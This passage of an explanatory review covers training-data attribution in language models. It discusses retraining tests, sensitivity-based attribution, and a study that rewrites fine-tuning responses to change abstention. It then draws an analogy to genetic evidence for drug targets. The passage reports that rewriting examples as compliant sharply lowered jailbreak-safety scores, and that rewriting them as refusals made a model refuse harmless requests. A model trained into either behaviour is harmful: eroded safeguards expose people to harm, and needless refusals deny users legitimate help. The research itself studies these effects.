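|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.6 | 8.9 | 42.9 | 42.8 |
| BM25 | 159.1 | 68.3 | 75.7 | 104.4 |
| TrackStar | 3.9 | 10.3 | 61.7 | 60.6 |
| Gecko (similarity of text embeddings) | 43.5 | 14.5 | 127.5 | 258.5 |
| Bidirectional method | 133.8 | 76.7 | 98.3 | 470.7 |

The bidirectional method did best with 20 passages on both datasets, but BM25 and Gecko each beat it once with a single passage. TrackStar may have scored poorly partly because Berdoz and colleagues left out its correction for the type of query. Even a step on one random passage changed the probability by 43% on the Gutenberg model, because the measure ignores the direction of each change and so random changes don't cancel out.

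By the symmetry argument, the method and the test measure nearly the same quantity, so a high score partly reflects that similarity. Retraining avoids this problem. Berdoz and colleagues retrained the Gutenberg model without the top 20, 50 or 100 passages, at most 0.6% of the training set. The loss on the generated text was consistently higher when the bidirectional method had chosen the passages than when BM25, TrackStar or Gecko had.

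The paper concludes that the tail-patch is a meaningful measure. The agreement is encouraging, but the retraining covered only four generated texts and didn't include a random deletion, so we can't tell how much of the increase would have happened anyway.

### When only the final model is available

Many people who want to explain a model didn't train it. They may have downloaded it, and even if they have the training data, they may not have the training code or any checkpoints. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, argue that such a person can't measure what an example contributed during training, but can measure how sensitive the finished model is to it. Their reference value comes from training the model further:

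sensitivity = average over seeds of (behaviour after further training without the example − behaviour after further training on everything)

The subtraction removes the change that an unfinished model would go through anyway. The experiments used the average result across all the deletions in place of the second term, which made the comparisons less noisy.

They compared eight gradient-based methods with this reference on four tabular datasets, on CIFAR-10 images and on movie-review sentences, averaging over 100 seeds. Gradient similarity often matched the reference well at first, but less well as further training continued. Influence functions were steadier but never matched it as well as gradient similarity did at its best. All the methods did much worse on images and text than on tabular data.

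A calculation with the earlier regression's curvature of 2.5 suggests why gradient similarity decays. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the model has a second, much flatter direction with a curvature of 0.1. If an example pushes equally hard in both directions at every step, the parameters move this far:

| Steps of further training | Curvature 2.5 | Curvature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
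| 10 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 6.34 |
| No limit | 0.40 | 10.00 |

Gradient similarity weights the two directions equally, which is accurate for a single step of further training. The influence function gives the flat direction 25 times as much weight, which is accurate only once further training has converged. In practice, further training stops somewhere in between, and no stopping point is obviously correct.

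Wei and colleagues found that averaging the reference over more seeds brought it closer to the results of all the methods, with most of the improvement coming from the first 10 or 20 seeds. But even a perfect estimate of sensitivity can miss the cause of a behaviour. A model that learned a fact from one document may keep it through any amount of further training without that document, so its sensitivity to the document would be close to zero.

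### Rewriting the responses

Deleting an example or changing its weight only alters how much the model learns from it. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) also changed what the model learns from it. They studied abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise. They fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 examples and used EK-FAC to rank the examples by their influence on abstention.

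They then took the 1,600 examples at the top of the ranking (2.5% of the data), which should encourage abstention, and the 1,600 at the bottom, which should discourage it. They retrained the model after deleting the examples, doubling their weight or rewriting their responses, and did the same with random groups.

Deleting or reweighting the examples had weak and inconsistent effects, often no better than doing the same to random examples and sometimes in the wrong direction. Using more examples or larger weights didn't help. Rewriting had much clearer effects. When the researchers replaced the responses with refusals such as "I am unable to provide a useful response", all four models abstained more. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined to answer:

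| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Top examples rewritten | Bottom examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

For OLMo2-7B, rewriting the top examples raised abstention by 13 percentage points, compared with 3 for rewriting random examples. Abstention fell when the responses were replaced with statements of willingness to help. Both effects grew with the number of examples rewritten.

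OLMo2-7B also refused some questions it should have answered. Its abstentions were correct 77% of the time before rewriting, 71% after rewriting the top-ranked examples and 68% after rewriting the bottom-ranked ones. But it hadn't learned to refuse everything, since the gains were largest for the two kinds of question used to compute the ranking. For questions that lacked necessary context, rewriting the selected examples often had less effect than rewriting random ones.

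Rewriting an example can have a larger effect than deleting it, because rewriting removes the original's effect and also adds the new version's. If an example adds 0.1 to a behaviour and its rewritten version would add 2, deleting it lowers the behaviour by 0.1, while rewriting it raises the behaviour by 1.9. When Luo and colleagues recalculated the influence scores after swapping in the refusals, the scores rose, and those of the bottom examples changed from negative to positive.

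The choice of examples also mattered. Both ends of the ranking contained many questions that were hard or impossible to answer, so refusing was a fitting response. In OLMo2-1B, selecting examples by influence had larger and longer-lasting effects than using TRAK, gradient similarity or a direct model-based measure of how unanswerable each question was. Selecting examples with OLMo2-1B's rankings also generally worked better than random selection in the other three models, which is further evidence that small models can help researchers choose data for larger ones.

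Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with OLMo2-7B, this time testing refusal of harmful requests. The table gives the scores on two safety tests, where higher is safer. The original model scored 0.792 on WildJailbreak and 0.841 on HarmBench.

| Change to 1,600 examples | WildJailbreak, top examples | WildJailbreak, random | HarmBench, top examples | HarmBench, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
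| Deleted | 0.784 | 0.763 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Weight doubled | 0.779 | 0.793 | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Rewritten as refusals | 0.880 | 0.795 | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewritten as willing to help | 0.334 | 0.346 | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Again, rewriting examples had a much larger effect than deleting them. But choosing the examples by influence helped more in some cases than in others. Teaching the model to comply lowered its WildJailbreak score almost as much with random examples as with the top-ranked ones. Rewriting the top-ranked examples as refusals also lowered the XSTest score from 0.516 to 0.252, which the researchers attribute to the model refusing harmless requests.

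Deletion worked much better in Yu and colleagues' retraining test, which removed documents about particular facts. A fact may depend on relatively few documents, whereas a general behaviour such as abstention could depend on small contributions from a large share of the 64,000 examples.

### Small genetic effects and successful drugs

Geneticists have a similar record with drugs. Most variants found by GWAS have tiny effects, which made some researchers doubt that they would be useful for medicine. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, tested this using 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease. A pair had genetic support if researchers had linked the target's gene to that disease or a very similar trait. They compared:

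relative success = (success rate with genetic support) / (success rate without it)

Drug programmes with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely as those without it to get from the first clinical trials to approval. If 10% of unsupported programmes succeeded, about 26% of supported ones would.

Neither the size of the variant's effect nor how common the variant was made a detectable difference to this ratio. Confidence about which gene was responsible did matter, and the ratio was 3.7 for evidence from a catalogue of mostly single-gene disorders, where the gene is usually clear. An earlier analysis, *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* (King, Davis and Degner, 2019), also found that genetic evidence more than doubled the chance of approval when the causal gene was clear.

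Much of this evidence is retrospective. Geneticists found the association between cholesterol and *HMGCR*, the gene for the enzyme that statins block, only after statins existed. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* therefore cautions that it is unclear how much choosing targets by their genetics would raise future success rates, but also that existing estimates may be too low. However, King and colleagues found that evidence from single-gene disorders predicted later successes. *ct-validation*, which offers open software for repeating the analysis, reports that the 2.6 figure is hard to reproduce because it relies on proprietary data.

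Drugs with genetic support succeed more often in trials, but that doesn't mean most genetic findings are good targets. Minikel and colleagues found that approved drugs targeted 2 of the 645 genes (0.3%) newly linked to type 2 diabetes by GWAS since 2020, compared with 4 of the 19 genes (21%) known from single-gene forms of the disease. The GWAS figure is low partly because companies have tested only about 1% of all genetically supported gene-disease pairs in people.

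### Explaining a behaviour and changing it

A cause that naturally varies little may explain little of the variation in an outcome, but changing it by a larger amount can still have a large effect. Suppose each copy of an allele lowers an enzyme's activity by 2% and cholesterol by 0.02 standard deviations. If the allele has a frequency of 50%, it explains 0.02% of the variation in cholesterol. If the response is proportional, a drug that lowers the enzyme's activity by 60% would lower cholesterol by 0.6 standard deviations, so the allele points to a powerful treatment.

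Deleting a training example is more like removing an allele, while rewriting it is more like giving a drug. An influence score predicts the effect of slightly changing the example's weight, so it may not predict the effect of replacing the response with a completely different one.

Changing a high-scoring example won't necessarily help either. Other examples may have the same effect as the one the researcher deletes, or the change may cause new problems, such as refusals of harmless requests. The example may also already have the kind of response the researcher wants. Luo and colleagues used the model's own activations to select the examples that scored as most unanswerable, then rewrote them as refusals. This had little effect, probably because many of the responses already declined to answer.

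Changing a behaviour by rewriting training examples does not show that those examples originally caused it. Statins can lower cholesterol in someone whose cholesterol is high because of diet. Similarly, rewriting 1,600 random examples was enough to make OLMo2-7B much less safe, although nobody would say that those examples had made it safe. Someone who wants to blame or pay the source of a behaviour needs evidence from deleting the chosen examples, with random and keyword controls. Someone who only wants to change the behaviour just needs evidence that rewriting the chosen examples works better than rewriting random ones and does no unacceptable harm elsewhere.
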